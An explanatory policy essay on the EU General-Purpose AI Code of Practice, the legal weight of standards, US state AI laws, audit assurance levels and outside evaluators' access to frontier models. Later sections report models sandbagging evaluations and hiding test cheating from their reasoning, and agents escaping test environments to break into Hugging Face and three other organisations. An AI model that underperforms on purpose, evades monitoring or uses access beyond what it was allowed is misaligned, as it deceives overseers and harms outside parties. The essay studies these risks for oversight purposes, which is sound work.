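In the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Oliver, Peukert and colleagues (2025) dropped the key performance indicators and told readers not to expect them in the final version. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. Industry pressure may not have been the only reason, since the drafters also wanted a simpler text and said they were avoiding unnecessary metrics to make the measures harder to circumvent. The third draft still had 16 commitments on systemic risk, compared with ten in the final chapter.

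The final chapter still contains many numbers, such as five samples, 20 business days and a year between assessments. Nearly all concern time, records, staff or security, and none limits how a model may behave. An outsider can check whether a Model Report arrived on time without learning whether the model is dangerous. The AI Office has to judge the danger by reading the company's argument and deciding whether it is convincing, which is harder than checking a KPI but probably more useful.

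### What companies were already doing

Much of the Code resembles policies that AI companies had adopted voluntarily. The first appeared in September 2023, and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to publish one. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the policies of the twelve companies that had published them. All twelve describe safeguards for released models and some form of accountability, and eleven describe how they protect a model from theft. Nine set capability thresholds, and nine describe conditions for halting a release. Only seven describe how they will elicit a model's full abilities in tests, so the Code's elicitation rules require something new of several companies.

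The same twelve companies' policies scored poorly when researchers at SaferAI, which rates AI companies' risk management, assessed their quality against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports a median score of 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. A company that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would have scored 54%.

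The Code deals with several of the gaps they found:

| Gap in the policies | Relevant part of the Code |
|---|---|
| Most companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for unknown risks | Open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour |
| Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate | Justified criteria for acceptable risk |
| Some companies weakened their commitments without a clear explanation | A log of how and why the Framework changed |
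| The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0% | An executive for risk who does not run research or products |
| Seven of the twelve scored 0% for involving internal auditors | An internal audit function or equivalent |

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a company could do better or worse in practice. The scoring criteria are also demanding, and Stelling and colleagues accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more worrying finding is that most of the companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, or would take them "as appropriate", which makes it hard to establish whether they have kept their word.

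The Code also uses "appropriate" throughout, but Samwald and colleagues define the word as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk, so a signatory cannot interpret it however it likes. Nobody could have required a company to do something it had only said it might consider, but the AI Office can argue that a particular measure was unsuitable.

### The study of Commitment 8

Under Commitment 8, signatories divide the management of systemic risk into four responsibilities. Samwald and colleagues describe one arrangement that signatories can adopt, as appropriate to their risks, to satisfy this part of the commitment:

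| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the board, or an independent body |
| Ownership | The executives who run research or products |
| Support and monitoring | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who does not run research or products |
| Assurance | Someone such as the head of internal audit |

This separation means that someone other than the person who wants to release a model also judges its risks. Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements. All signatories must also provide enough staff, money, information and computing power to the people responsible.

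*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the European Commission in October 2026, examines how to interpret these rules. It considers the ordinary meaning of the text, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the rules. It also notes how the rules reflect good practice in other safety-critical industries. It concentrates on the allocation of responsibilities, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and provides a detailed checklist for companies.

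Such a checklist should make companies easier to compare, but it can only produce process evidence. An assessor could confirm that a company has a chief risk officer who does not run its products, and still not know whether anyone listens to that person. The Code's examples of a healthy risk culture may be more revealing. They include anonymous surveys in which staff feel able to raise concerns, reporting channels that people actually use, and no retaliation against anyone who reports systemic risks to the authorities.

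### Who has signed, and how OpenAI says it complies

In September 2026 the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Seven of the twelve companies in METR's comparison had signed that chapter, and the five that had not included Meta and NVIDIA. DeepSeek was also missing from the list.

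Providers without systemic-risk models may also sign the chapter, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, so the number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies carry out the assessments described above. There is no deadline for signing. Companies that do not sign must show by other means that they comply with the AI Act, and a signature is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

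OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May. The document summarises the Framework OpenAI has under the Code and also serves as the framework that Californian law requires. OpenAI's Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance with the Code, and the subsidiary's board oversees systemic risk.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) listed the company's pre-release tests, published reports on models and work with outside experts. Its main example was cybersecurity, where a trusted-access programme helps legitimate defenders use OpenAI's models while trying to reduce misuse. The Code suggests limiting access to vetted users as one safeguard. The example shows that OpenAI has adopted a relevant safeguard, but not how much risk remains.

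The summary is less complete on some other risks. For harmful manipulation, OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and sets out no tiers, though the Code requires measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks. OpenAI argues that monitoring a system after release often deals with manipulation better than testing a model beforehand. That may be true, since influence operations depend heavily on how people use a model, but the Code also requires model evaluations. The full Framework, which the AI Office can read, may contain tiers that the summary leaves out.

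OpenAI's rule for routine updates is also looser than the Code's. Under the Code, one ground for skipping a six-monthly update is that the model's capabilities, tendencies and affordances (what its tools and setting allow it to do) have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if the model's capabilities have not "materially changed". Taken literally, this would let it skip the update for a model that had gained access to a server but scored the same on every benchmark. OpenAI promises a separate update if a new use or integration in its own systems materially increases the risk, but it would first have to conclude that access to the server had done so.

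## What following a code or standard counts for in law

Following the Code is one way for a company to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act, but it can try to do so in other ways. If OpenAI skipped an update that the Code requires, it would therefore not automatically break the Act. A harmonised standard has a stronger legal effect than the Code, while an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and NIST guidance have weaker effects.

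| What the firm follows | Legal effect | Who has to show what |
|---|---|---|
| A harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal | The law presumes that the firm meets the requirements the standard covers | An authority that disagrees has to disprove it |
| The Code | The firm can use it to demonstrate compliance | The firm shows that it adheres, and the AI Office can still disagree |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | None under the AI Act | The firm explains how its certificate bears on the Act's requirements |
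| NIST guidance | None by itself, but it can support a defence in Texas | The firm shows that it substantially complies with the guidance |

### The presumption of conformity

Under Article 40 of the Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 40*), high-risk systems and general-purpose models that conform to a cited harmonised standard are presumed to meet the Act's requirements, but only those the standard covers. The European Commission explains that this presumption shifts the burden of proof to public authorities. An authority can still disprove conformity with good enough evidence.

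A harmonised standard gives a presumption of conformity with the Act only once the Commission has cited it. Until then, it is an ordinary European standard. Adam Leon Smith points out in *Understanding the different types of standards relevant to EU AI Act compliance* that the standards bodies could in theory adopt a text that is "gibberish, blank, or plain wrong". Each cited standard has an annex that maps the Act's requirements to its clauses, so a firm can see which requirements the presumption covers.

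The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose a harmonised standard on accuracy existed and the CV firm followed it, but a national authority thought that no tool should wrongly reject more than 25% of suitable applicants. The firm measured 27%, and the true rate is probably between 24% and 30%. At 95% confidence, neither the authority nor the firm could show whether the rate is above or below 25%. The firm would probably win with the presumption and lose without it. A court might accept less than 95% confidence, but some cases would be close whatever level it required.

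For now the firm would have no presumption on accuracy, because the only cited standard, EN 18286, covers quality management. The wording of Article 40 leaves a little doubt about whether that standard gives a presumption on quality management, but the risk to a firm that relies on it seems small. The article's first paragraph grants the presumption for the requirements on high-risk systems, whereas the duty to have a quality management system is in the next section of the Act. However, the Commission cited the standard, and a sentence that the European Union added to Article 40 in July 2026 mentions a presumption for both sections.

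### What the Code counts for

Article 53(4) of the Act lets providers of general-purpose models rely on a code of practice to demonstrate that they meet the article's duties, which include transparency and copyright. Article 55(2) does the same for systemic-risk duties, but only "until a harmonised standard is published". Complying with the standard would then give providers a presumption of conformity. A provider that uses neither a code nor a standard must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission could enforce these duties from 2 August 2026.

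Article 56, which covers the codes, originally allowed the Commission to approve a code through an implementing act, a binding legal measure. The European Union removed that power in July 2026. The Commission now publishes an assessment of whether a code covers the duties in Articles 53 and 55, taking account of the opinion of a board of member states' representatives. The recital explaining the change gives as a reason that codes have "limited legal effect" and "do not grant a presumption of conformity".

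Signing the Code does not give a provider a presumption of conformity. The European Commission describes the presumption as "unique to harmonised standards", and the 2026 recital leaves no real doubt that codes do not confer it. Some commentary gets this wrong. CSET (2025), the Georgetown University research centre, described the "presumption of conformity" as a strong incentive to sign the Code, and took it to mean that regulators will assume signatories comply with the Act. The mistake is easy to make because the Commission itself also writes that providers "can rely on this chapter to comply". Samwald and colleagues state that adherence is not "conclusive evidence", but this does not rule out a presumption, because a presumption is not conclusive either.

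Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, under *Article 41* in the European Commission's online edition of the AI Act. The Commission can write them if no harmonised standard is likely to be cited in the Official Journal within a reasonable time and the standards bodies have, for example, refused its request, missed the deadline or done too little about fundamental rights. Common specifications are also harder to ignore than a harmonised standard, because a provider that departs from them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent.

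CSET was still right that companies have an incentive to sign. A signatory knows which method the AI Office expects and does not have to invent and defend its own. This gives it some certainty about the method but not about the result. If the AI Office thought the CV firm's supplier had released a model with too high a risk of cyberattacks, the supplier would have to defend its reasons for judging the risk acceptable, even though it had signed the Code.

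The Code will probably keep this role for some time, because the standards that CEN and CENELEC are writing for the Act concern high-risk systems. If a standard does replace it, providers could lose the option of relying on the Code before they gain a presumption of conformity. This could happen if "published" in the Act means publication by the standards bodies rather than citation in the Official Journal, which Smith notes typically comes months or even years later. The Commission would presumably try to avoid this gap, but the text does not rule it out.

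### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate counts for

A certificate for ISO/IEC 42001 gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act. This did not change when CEN adopted the text as a European standard, because the Commission had asked for a different standard on quality management and cited that one.

The certificate can still be useful evidence. Smith explains that a provider may use any standard to support its case, including one it wrote itself, as long as it documents how the standard's requirements connect to those of the Act. The CV firm could use its internal audit reports to show that staff follow the testing procedure. It would need to argue separately that a 27% rate of wrongful rejection is appropriate.

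### Texas and Colorado

NIST guidance binds nobody unless a law or contract refers to it. The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* does so in a limited way. A defendant is not liable for a violation of the state's AI law that it discovers through any of four routes:

- feedback from a developer, a user of the system or anyone else who believes a violation has occurred
- testing, including red-teaming
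- following a state agency's guidelines
- an internal review, if the firm substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognised framework for AI risk management

The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon calls this protection "self-discovery" in *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill*. NIST's profile matters only for the fourth route, so a firm that finds a violation by red-teaming need not have followed any framework. A firm that relies on the profile must still have discovered the violation. ISO/IEC 42001 would plausibly count as another recognised framework, and a certificate would be convenient evidence of substantial compliance with it.

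The Texas defence also refers to the "most recent version" of the NIST profile, so a revision by NIST could change what a firm has to do to qualify without a vote in Texas.

The defence has limited value for a CV-screening firm. Texas prohibits developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully, and a difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to show that intent. A tool that unintentionally shortlisted 38% of the men and 31% of the women would probably not break this law, whether or not the firm followed a framework. It also seems unlikely that a firm would discover in a review that it had intended to discriminate, although managers might discover that one employee had. The law separately presumes that everyone used reasonable care unless someone shows otherwise, even if they followed no framework. The defence covers only actions by the attorney general under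 this law, so it would not help a firm if an applicant sued under ordinary discrimination law.

Colorado used to give more credit for following NIST's framework. Its 2024 AI Act required organisations that used AI for important decisions to take reasonable care, and they could show this with a risk-management programme consistent with the framework, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). The governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) reports that the new law takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it.

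Colorado's new law drops the duty of care, the risk-management programme, the annual impact assessments and the affirmative defences, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*. Without the duty of care, a firm has less need to prove it was careful. Guides that still recommend following NIST's framework as a defence in Colorado are therefore out of date.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) gives applicants specific rights instead. An employer that rejects a Colorado applicant with the help of a ranking tool has 30 days to explain in plain language what part the tool played. The applicant can ask for a human review, as far as commercially reasonable, by someone who does not "default to the system output". The CV firm must tell employers about the tool's known limitations and material updates, and keep its records for at least three years.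 The employer's duties apply even if it has an excellent risk-management programme.

### References, adoptions and crosswalks

Many of these documents refer to one another, but a reference does not always carry legal weight. In a standard, a normative reference makes another document indispensable, while an informative one only offers help. If a harmonised standard on accuracy had a normative reference to an ISO/IEC document on sampling, a firm relying on the standard would have to follow that document too. Smith explains that the ISO/IEC document's legal effect would come entirely from the harmonised standard. EN 18286 avoids normative references by design, and its tables mapping it to other standards are in informative annexes. This leaves firms free to choose their methods, but also means two firms can conform to EN 18286 and test their products quite differently.

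When CEN adopts an ISO standard, it copies the whole text without changing the requirements and gives the document a European title. Any presumption of conformity still depends on the Commission.

The Code refers to standards more loosely. In a recital, Samwald and colleagues write that signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" as far as these cover the chapter's provisions. The CV firm's supplier could use an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as evidence that it has an internal audit function, which the Code expects. The certificate would not help with elicitation, for which ISO/IEC 42001 has no rules equivalent to the Code's. In another recital, Samwald and colleagues encourage alternative methods that are more efficient and demonstrably at least as safe. They say such methods deserve consideration for wider adoption, but they do not promise that the AI Office will accept them.

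NIST publishes crosswalks, tables that pair parts of its framework with parts of other documents, including ISO/IEC 42001. Suppose one row pairs Govern 1.1, which calls for an organisation to understand, manage and document its legal requirements, with clause 5.2 of ISO/IEC 42001, which calls for its AI policy to include a commitment to meet applicable requirements. The row shows that the two passages cover the same subject, so the CV firm could keep its evidence for both in one file.

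It does not show that meeting one means meeting the other. A policy with the sentence "We will meet all applicable requirements" could satisfy that part of clause 5.2 even if the firm did not know which laws apply. A list of every relevant law would meet much of Govern 1.1 but would not contain the commitment that ISO requires. A firm could have both and still sell a tool that discriminates.

A crosswalk, a table that matches legal requirements to a standard's clauses, also has no legal effect of its own. A consultant's table pairing ISO/IEC 42001 with the AI Act creates no presumption of conformity, however accurate it is. The annex to a cited harmonised standard looks similar, but it describes a presumption that the Act creates.

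### Whether following a process should protect a firm

One argument for legal credit is that it encourages firms to test their products carefully. Such testing produces records that an opponent could use against the firm, so avoiding it may be safer. The Texas defence gives firms less reason to fear this. Credit also lets firms find out in advance what will satisfy the law and how much it will cost. This probably matters most to small firms, which can't afford to design a method and then defend it in court.

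The objection is that a firm's good procedure does not help the applicant it rejected. If the firm has a defence, the applicant may bear the harm from a fault that only the firm could have prevented. The standards bodies also have little evidence that the practices they prescribe reduce failures, so the law may be rewarding firms for paperwork.

Much depends on what a firm must do once it knows about the harm, and the Texas statute has two different rules on this. A firm that receives a notice of violation from the attorney general can avoid an action if, within 60 days, it corrects the violation, documents the correction and changes its policies where necessary. The self-discovery defence does not expressly require the firm to correct anything, though a court might be reluctant to protect a firm that found a violation and continued it. The first rule seems better because it gives the firm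 credit for care without letting the harm continue.

European law limits the problem by applying the presumption only to what a standard covers, so EN 18286 does not protect a firm whose tool is inaccurate. That limit could weaken when the standard on accuracy arrives, because it will probably regulate how providers choose their accuracy thresholds without setting one for every use. A firm that followed the standard might then be presumed to have appropriate accuracy, even though the standard mostly covered how the firm chose its threshold. If the standard allowed weak justifications, the CV firm could use the presumption to defend its 27%, and the authority would need strong evidence of its own about how the tool treats applicants.

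## Who checks, and what they are allowed to see

An authority that wanted to dispute the CV firm's 27% figure would need someone to test the tool on applicants the firm had not chosen. Checking the company that trained the underlying model is harder, because it holds most of the evidence and usually decides which outsiders see it. Assessors can conclude more when they have more access, more time and more freedom to report problems.

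### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for audits of frontier AI companies. At each higher level, the auditor takes less on trust. Suppose the CV firm's supplier claims that its new model cannot break into a well-defended network without human help. Applied to that claim, the levels might work like this:

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the auditor might find | What the auditor could conclude |
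|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Tests of one system, and a good deal of information from the company | The model solves more hacking tasks than the company reported | The claim holds for this system, if the company's information is accurate |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, and less of the company's word | An unreported internal test in which the model did better | The claim also fits the company's internal records |
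| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions still, across all relevant systems and processes | A stronger version that only staff use | The claim holds across the company, barring careful deception |
| AAL-4 | Enough verification to exclude any deception that matters | A stronger version that the company had hidden | The company has hidden nothing that would change the answer |

Brundage and colleagues describe AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommend it as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Even good auditors today therefore assume the company is fairly honest, as the certifier of PIP's breast implants did for ten years.

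The level also affects how long an auditor has to stay involved. A finding can become misleading within days or weeks if the company changes the model or the software around it. Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds, and to lapse when those conditions change. Auditors would review slow-moving matters such as safety culture from time to time, return after a major release or incident, and use software to watch continuously for smaller changes.

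Several co-authors work for organisations that test AI models, so they could benefit from more demand for audits. But they call for a body to audit the auditors, with the power to withdraw accreditation, which would make their work harder.

### How limited access hides dangerous capabilities

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, examine what access outside evaluators need to find out what a model can do. Black-box access lets an evaluator send the model prompts and read its answers, and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds some internal data, such as the probabilities the model assigns to possible next words. White-box access lets the evaluator examine all the model's internal workings and retrain it.

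Evaluators can miss a dangerous capability if they can test only the commercial product, because its safeguards may block the answers they need to see. A company can solve this problem by supplying a version without refusals, even under black-box access. Evaluators can also miss a capability if they are allowed too few requests. If a model completes a certain attack once in every 50 attempts on average, an evaluator has about a one in three chance of seeing it succeed in 20 attempts and a 98% chance in 200. Grey-box access can make estimates more precise for the same number of attempts, because the evaluator can use the model's probabilities as well as its answers.

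A model may also underperform on purpose, which is known as sandbagging. Without the model's written reasoning, an evaluator may be unable to tell whether it failed or did not try. METR warned in 2025 that its tests of OpenAI's o3 were "not robust to sandbagging" and that it had limited information for interpreting the results. Uuk concludes in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) that METR could not have detected sandbagging without access to the model's internal reasoning. Even that access might not be enough, since models that cheat in tests often do not mention it in their written reasoning.

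Evaluators need time to design tests for the particular model, fix faults in them and run them again. According to Charnock and colleagues, they usually get days rather than weeks. Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. More time can also prevent false alarms by letting evaluators check whether a worrying result was a fluke.

Charnock and colleagues combine access, information and time into three access levels:

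| Level | Access to the model | Information | When it might be suitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a model with low systemic risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A large improvement in capabilities |
| AL3 | White-box | Comprehensive | A step-change in capabilities, or a release that depends on the results |

Useful information for evaluators includes details of the training data, the company's own test results and an explanation of how its safeguards work. If evaluators know what the company tested, they can look for problems it missed.

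The Code calls for "appropriate" access, which it defines as covering best practice, the state of the art and more innovative processes. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as AL1, AL2 and AL3, but the Code does not use those levels itself. A signatory could argue that AL1 is appropriate for a powerful new model because the definition requires only best practice. The AI Office could reply that access must also be suitable for assessing the risk, and that black-box tests cannot determine whether the model is hiding something.

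### Outside evaluators under the Code

Besides running its own tests, a signatory of the Code's Safety and Security chapter must have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model for each systemic risk. It is exempt if the model is "similarly safe or safer" with regard to that risk, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite searching early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

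The second exception is sensible while there are few good evaluators, but it gives companies an incentive to offer evaluators poor terms. If the CV firm's supplier offers five days of black-box access and a low fee, the best evaluators may decline, and the supplier can then say that it searched. The AI Office would have to examine the terms of the offer to know whether the search was serious.

Industry wanted the Code to be more flexible and recognise other methods, such as bug bounties, which pay outsiders for the faults they find. Bounties attract people with unusual skills at little cost. However, participants don't have to examine any particular risk, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that a model is safe.

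The best reason for flexibility is security. Evaluators who can retrain a model and study its filters learn how to misuse it, and a leak would help attackers. They can also use the probabilities from grey-box access to work out parts of the model's design, which competitors would like to know. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. Companies also have few staff who can set up secure access, and a long evaluation may delay a release.

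Charnock and colleagues think companies can probably manage these risks with methods from other industries. Evaluators can use sensitive features through a controlled interface without receiving the model itself, read confidential documents in a supervised room, and sign non-disclosure agreements. A single liaison can reduce the demands on other staff. Some more advanced tools would let outsiders run tests without seeing anything secret, but they are still too slow or cumbersome for routine use on large models.

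These replies are convincing for test results and records, which a company can already show in a reading room, but less so for full white-box access, because one theft of a frontier model could do more harm than the evaluation prevents. It therefore seems reasonable to vary access with the risk, as long as the company does not decide alone how great the risk is.

### Scoring the evaluators

The AI Office is developing a system to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It presented a proposal at an online workshop on 15 July 2026 and published a report on 21 October. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, evaluators should know the field they are testing, have the skills to assess systemic risk, and be free from the provider's managerial, financial or operational influence.

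Experts from 19 organisations attended. They suggested clarifying the scoring system and the criteria for financial and management independence. The AI Office describes the feedback as positive, with some questions and concerns, and says its views may change as the field develops.

Financial independence is hard to score because providers generally hire these evaluators. Suppose one evaluator earns 60% of its income from a single AI company, and another earns 10% from each of six. The first has more to lose from annoying its main client, but the second may worry about its reputation with all six. A rule based only on the largest client's share of income would favour the second, although both earn 60% of their income from AI companies.

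In its *Call for participants* (2026), the European Commission asked for people with experience in evaluating models, a record of influential work on the subject, or both. These criteria make sense, but some participants were presumably commenting on the rules the AI Office would use to score them.

The AI Office is also considering a closer check called embedded evaluation, in which independent outsiders get access like an employee's to a provider's models, staff and documents for an extended period. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November seeks proposals for a workshop in January 2027. Its questions include whether evaluators should see models that the provider uses only internally, who should settle disputes over the scope of the work, and on what grounds a provider could delay or redact the findings. If evaluators see everything but can publish only what the provider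 approves, they give the public little more assurance than the provider does, though a regulator with the full report would learn much more.

### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and information instead of relying on companies' cooperation, and to fine providers that refuse or give misleading answers. It can evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, or to judge compliance when the information it has gathered is not enough. It can then require the provider to comply with the AI Act or reduce the risk. A Commission spokesman said in September that the Office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

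*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the access the European Commission can request for an evaluation. This may include the source code, the model's parameters, the computers that run it, and every level of access the provider gives its own employees. The provider must not impose technical limits that materially impede the evaluation. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the tests. Otherwise the provider could learn from the logs what the evaluators were looking for and adjust the model before the next round.

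On paper, this access is at least as deep as AL3, the highest level Charnock and colleagues propose. It also goes further than the access given to notified bodies, which must exhaust other reasonable means before they request a high-risk system's parameters. But if the AI Office only wants to check compliance, it too has to start with documents, and a provider could avoid the evaluation if its documents are persuasive.

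The Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. When judging their independence, it considers shared ownership, staff and resources, and contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, criticised the draft rules as weaker than those for other EU experts. The European Medicines Agency bars experts who worked in the industry within the previous three years, and the European Food Safety Authority requires declarations covering the previous five. Uuk nevertheless proposed treating past ties leniently until August 2028, because so many people with the right skills work for AI companies.

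The final text is somewhat stricter than the draft. Experts must now declare their interests, and the Commission can end an appointment if serious doubts arise about an expert's independence. A recent contract with a provider still does not automatically exclude anyone. The regulation also sets no minimum length for an evaluation, so the Commission decides how long its experts get. Uuk had wanted a minimum that depended on the model's complexity and risk.

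The AI Office will also need enough people to use these powers. About 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to a report for Agence Europe by Pisonero Hernández. That may be enough to read Model Reports closely, but evaluating several frontier models at once would probably require outside help.

### The first requests for information

The AI Office used its new powers for the first time on 24 August. Mätzler notes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their duties under Article 55 of the Act. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that these requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use models. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* adds that the Commission also asked about copyright.

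Further requests went to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents escaped their testing environments. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered these documents insufficient, according to Constantin.

A panel of independent scientists that advises the AI Office contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says the companies had to report every case in which a model breached containment, whether it affected the EU, and what they changed as a result. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

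| Subject of the questions | Kind of evidence sought |
|---|---|
| Security, including whether models can break out of their environments | Mostly process, though the answer could include tests of the barriers |
| Outside evaluation | Process, plus behaviour if the provider supplies the results |
| Monitoring of use | Process |
| Every breach of containment | Behaviour |
| Effects on the EU | Consequences of that behaviour |
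| Changes to risk assessment, safety and security | Process |
| Whether new models are harder to monitor | Behaviour, and how well the company's monitoring copes with it |

The August questions were mainly about process and the later ones more about behaviour. This order is sensible because a regulator with little information can ask every company the same questions about its practices, but needs a particular incident before it can ask what a model did. The complete list of breaches may be the most valuable item, since a company that publishes only its most newsworthy incident does not show how often such incidents happen.

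All these answers come from the companies. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three non-profits object that the most demanding duties in the Act rest on providers' own declarations. They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations, including claims about computing power and test results. The threat of a fine makes a company less likely to lie, but does not help if the company never noticed a breach.

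The Commission may open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission says it is still assessing the companies' replies. The Act exempts research, which creates a legal difficulty because the incidents happened during tests. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as failures of risk assessment. If the exemption applies, the Act may not cover some of the most dangerous stages of a model's development, when the model has its full abilities and few of its safeguards.

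### Three US state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on large frontier developers, and only Illinois requires an independent audit.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. It requires developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, protect whistleblowers, and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, but it does not limit how dangerous a model may be. When developers release a new frontier model, they must also disclose how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing it. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so.

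New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish safety frameworks. They must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, and a first violation can cost them up to $1 million, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, 2026).

Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the start of 2027 and will require an independent audit every year from 2028, the first such duty in any state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The value of these audits will depend on the criterion auditors use to judge the developer. Laws of this type contain no pass mark for models, so the obvious criterion is the developer's own framework.

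An audit of that kind would provide third-party evidence about process. Suppose the CV firm's supplier promised in its framework to run 200 hacking tasks before each release and to hold back any model that solved more than 60%. An auditor could confirm from the records that the supplier ran the tasks and that the model solved 38%. The auditor would not have to run any tasks or judge whether 60% was too high. The audit would still catch a supplier that skipped its tests, and it would be more useful if the auditor reran some of them. SaferAI's low scores for companies' frameworks suggest that following one perfectly may be weak evidence of safety.

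### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what a closer check can add. The review, published on 20 October, covers Anthropic's conclusion that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July 2026, and the evidence for that conclusion. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend.

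METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm. It gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

How long the conclusion holds depends on why the risk is low. Good safeguards may also keep the risk low for the next model. But if the risk is low because the model's abilities are limited, each improvement weakens the case, and the methods that failed to rule out misalignment this year will be no better next year unless Anthropic changes them. A reader who saw only that METR agreed with Anthropic would miss this distinction.

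Seeing examples that Anthropic left out of the public version of its report also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. An equally skilled evaluator with only the published text would have been too optimistic. The public still cannot examine those examples and has to trust METR's reading of them, but METR was at least free to publish an unfavorable one.

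### Who pays the auditor

The best evidence on whether auditors report bad news comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions every year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, describes a two-year experiment run with the state's pollution regulator.

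They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system differed in several ways:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Other technical staff repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average, with the largest reductions among the worst polluters.

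The experiment is unusually strong evidence because the plants that got the new system were chosen at random and the researchers measured the pollution themselves. But random assignment of auditors, central payment and repeat measurements were introduced together, and any of them might account for most of the effect, so the experiment does not show that the source of the money was what mattered. Auditors elsewhere may also face stronger professional rules or have more of a reputation to lose.

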